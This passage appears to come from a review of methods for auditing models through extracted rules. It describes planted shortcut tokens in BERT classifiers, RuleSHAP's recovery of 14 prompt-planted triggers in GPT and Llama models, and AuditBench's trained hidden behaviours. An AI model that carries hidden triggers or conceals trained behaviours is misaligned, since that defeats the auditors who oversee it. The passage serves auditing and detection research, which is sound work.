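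They also showed that this can mislead people. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail, then fitted three rule sets to its outputs. They gave law students either the model's actual rules or one of the three imitations, and asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
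|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race and gender, plus past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part, about ten per group, but the differences between groups are very large, even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned everyone that the rules showed correlations, not causes. The most trusted rule set disagreed with the model on only about 144 of roughly 8,000 test defendants, so a reader could tell almost nothing from its fidelity about whether it left out race and gender, which it did.

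### Planting a rule through training

Knowing the rule used to label the data isn't enough to know what a network learned, as the synthetic sepsis data showed. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by planting shortcuts in BERT and LSTM classifiers and checking that the classifiers used them. They inserted made-up tokens into some training texts and set the labels to match. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

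On new texts with planted tokens, every classifier trained this way was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original texts scored 50%, the same as guessing. This is strong evidence that the planted tokens decided the output. Bastings and colleagues then tested whether word scores ranked those tokens highest, and some of the most popular scoring methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues did not extract rules, but rules built from those methods' scores would start with the wrong words.

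### Turning topics and explanations into scores

Sovrano tested rules instead of word scores, and planted the triggers without any training. The source models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model generated thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality, such as "Zumba" or "child marriage", then explained each topic in response to a simple request.

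Before extracting rules, Sovrano replaced all the text with ordered scores. The model rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, including how common, positive, controversial or technically complicated it is in texts on the web. Each explanation received seven scores. Standard tools measured its length in characters, sentiment, subjectivity and Gunning fog index, which is higher for text that is harder to read. The model judged how far the explanation overloaded the reader, oversimplified the topic or framed it in a slanted way.

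The extracted rules have the form "if a topic is uncommon and positive, the explanation is longer". Their conditions are abstractions like GloVE's concepts, so the words "uncommon" and "positive" need not appear in the text. The rules predict properties of an explanation but cannot be used to generate one, so there is no accuracy gap to measure.

### The 14 triggers

To plant a trigger, Sovrano used a program outside the model. The program looked up the topic's saved scores and, if they met a condition, added an instruction to the prompt. There were three sets of instructions:

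| Type | Condition on the topic's scores | Added instruction | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | commonality of 4 or less | write one short sentence (otherwise, several paragraphs) | 3 |
| Conjunctive | commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more | write several paragraphs; if positivity is at least 4, also use subjective, negative framing | 5 |
| Non-convex | as in the conjunctive set, plus a separate condition: interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5 | as in the conjunctive set; for the separate condition, use convoluted language | 6 |

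"Non-convex" here means the values that trigger the behaviour have gaps between them. Sovrano counts each pairing of a condition with an output score it affects as one trigger, so three sets of instructions produce 14 triggers.

### How RuleSHAP works

RuleSHAP adapts RuleFit, a standard method from 2008 that takes candidate rules from decision trees and keeps a small selection. It adds guidance from SHAP and handles one output score, such as length, at a time:

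1. **Total the SHAP values.** SHAP estimates how much each property contributes to the output score for each topic. This normally requires changing one property and rerunning the model, but nobody can ask about "Zumba, but less common". RuleSHAP instead finds the existing topic whose scores are closest to the altered ones and uses its explanation. A property's total importance is the average size of its SHAP values plus their standard deviation. RuleSHAP then rescales the totals to add up to 1.
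2. **Grow trees guided by the totals.** At each level, a tree can split on roughly one randomly chosen property, and properties with higher totals are more likely to come up. Each path through a tree becomes a candidate rule.
3. **Select a few rules.** RuleSHAP predicts the output score by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\lVert v-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\varepsilon}$$

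4. **Rank the remaining rules** by the size of their weights.

In the formula, $v$ contains the output scores, $X$ records which rules apply to which topics, and $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength, $\rho_j$ is the average importance of the properties in rule $j$, and the tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose commonality has an importance of 0.40, positivity 0.30 and technical complexity 0.05. A rule about the first two has an average of 0.35, so each unit of weight adds a penalty of about 2.9. Adding a condition on technical complexity lowers the average to 0.25 and raises the penalty per unit to 4, which discourages irrelevant conditions.

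RuleFit also lowers the rank of rules that apply to very few or nearly all topics. RuleSHAP drops this step because a planted behaviour may affect only a few topics.

### Exact recovery

A trigger counts as exactly recovered if a rule has the right conditions and the right output score. Sovrano reports the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a trigger 1 point if the matching rule comes first, a half if it comes second, and so on. When only first place counts, this is simply the share of triggers recovered. The published shares convert to these counts, with RuleFit first and RuleSHAP second:

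| Model | One variable (of 3) | Conjunctive (of 5) | Non-convex (of 6) | All (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 / 2 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 5 / 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 7 / 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 8 |
| All models | 40% / 67% | 32% / 72% | 27% / 40% | 31% / 57% |

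RuleSHAP was clearly better than RuleFit, especially on conjunctive triggers. Ordinary decision trees recovered none, probably because the paths through a large tree pick up extra conditions. The guidance in step 2 mattered most. RuleSHAP recovered 13 of the 70 triggers without it, and 33 without the guidance in step 3.

The lists contain between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor would depend on the ranking. An auditor who trusted the top rule for each planted effect would have the exact condition 57% of the time, with no indication of which rules were right.

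RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit depends heavily on the three scores that the model judged itself. On the eight triggers per model measured with those scores, RuleSHAP recovered 18 of 40 and RuleFit only 5. On the six per model measured with standard tools, the improvement was modest: RuleSHAP recovered 22 of 30 and RuleFit 17. Sovrano treats the judged scores as supplementary because a model may be a biased judge.

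SHAP alone produces no rules, so Sovrano checked only whether it ranked a relevant property first. SHAP did so 42% of the time on each GPT model and 33% on each Llama model. For the one-variable trigger, it ranked commonality first on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but, based on the published scores, fourth on Llama 3.1 70B and seventh on the 8B model.

### Functional fidelity

An extracted rule can differ from the trigger and still pick out almost the same topics. Sovrano therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare the topics that matched the highest-ranked rules with those that set off the trigger. The MCC is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. Sovrano reports only medians across the five models, not separate figures for each model or type of trigger.

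| Rules used | RuleSHAP | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Top 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The two methods are almost equal in functional fidelity, although RuleSHAP found the exact condition nearly twice as often. As with the "refund" problem, whether this matters depends on what an auditor needs to know. Either method will do about equally well for finding which topics are affected, but functional fidelity does not reflect most of the difference in how well they identify what triggers the behaviour.

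### Which triggers the rules missed

In most failures, the best rule had the right output score or direction but at least one wrong condition or threshold. These failures were most common on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only 4,179 topics, compared with 6,858 to 10,544 for the other models. Sovrano suggests this left too little data to tell similar conditions apart.

Non-convex triggers were the hardest to recover. The condition on interdisciplinarity was meant to make explanations harder to read, but on at least one model the correlation between interdisciplinarity and the fog index was 0.058. Either the model barely followed the instruction or the index captured little of the change, so any method had little to find.

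The 40% success rate on these triggers may also be too high. A path through a tree can contain only one range for each property, so no single rule can express "1, 3 or 5". RuleSHAP still scored 100% on GPT-4o's six directly measured triggers, which include the effect on readability, so a rule that stated only part of the condition must have counted as a success. Other triggers in this group are not really non-convex. For example, the top rule for the length of GPT-4o's explanations was the condition carried over from the conjunctive set.

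### Models without planted triggers

Sovrano also ran RuleSHAP on the unmodified models and found, for instance, that GPT-4o wrote longer, more readable explanations of common topics, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations were harder to read when the topic was technical. On Llama 3.1 8B, Sovrano extracted rules from five random samples of topics and checked them on the rest, where the effects went in the same direction 97% of the time. These patterns are evidently stable, but nobody knows the true conditions behind them, so this test can't show whether the rules match those conditions.

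Sovrano also used a rule to change the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. The rule linked the model's subjective writing to dense, uncommon and negative topics. When Sovrano told the model to be objective on the 173 topics that matched, the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. The same instruction would probably make explanations of other topics more objective too, so the drop is weak evidence that the rule is right. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses to test, not as causes.

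The topic scores were fairly stable. When Sovrano reworded the rating prompts for 80 topics, 87.5% of ratings stayed the same and 99.8% stayed within one point. A one-point change can still move a topic across a threshold, but this could not happen in the main test, because the extraction methods used the same saved scores as the program that set off the triggers.

### From planted rules to trained behaviour

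The planted conditions were part of an outside program, not the models. They determined when the program added an instruction to a model's input, such as to write one short sentence. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can reconstruct a short program from the scores that the program used. This is a useful minimum standard because a method that fails it is unlikely to handle anything harder.

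Success is weaker evidence about behaviour that training produced, which may depend on something nobody scored, such as whether the prompt mentions a particular country. A method limited to the 11 properties could then return only a correlated condition, and might still have high fidelity. Results may also not carry over between training methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 models and found that auditors' success depended heavily on the training method.

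The benchmark also did not test rules over words. Sovrano left out GELPE because it handles only the presence of words in text classification, and GloVE because its code was not available.

A follow-up study applies RuleSHAP to arithmetic, a skill that models learned in training. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, point out that methods like RuleSHAP usually have no link to a model's internals. They first used RuleSHAP to extract rules that predict which problems a model would get right, from conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Guided by these rules, they searched for internal units that changed the model's answers when set to their average value. They then ran RuleSHAP again to predict which answers each unit would change.

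Sovrano and colleagues found 135 such units in Qwen2-7B, which solved 71.8% of the problems. Rules for 114 of them had an MCC of at least 0.70 on problems held back for testing. On a smaller Qwen2 model, only 12 of 40 units had rules that good. The Qwen2-7B result is also less certain than it looks, because only 41 units reached the same threshold when they fitted and scored the rules on all the data, which would normally be easier.

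This is better evidence than matching outputs, because each rule predicts the effect of an intervention inside the model. But the explanation is narrower, since a rule can show which problems depend on a unit without showing how the model solves them.
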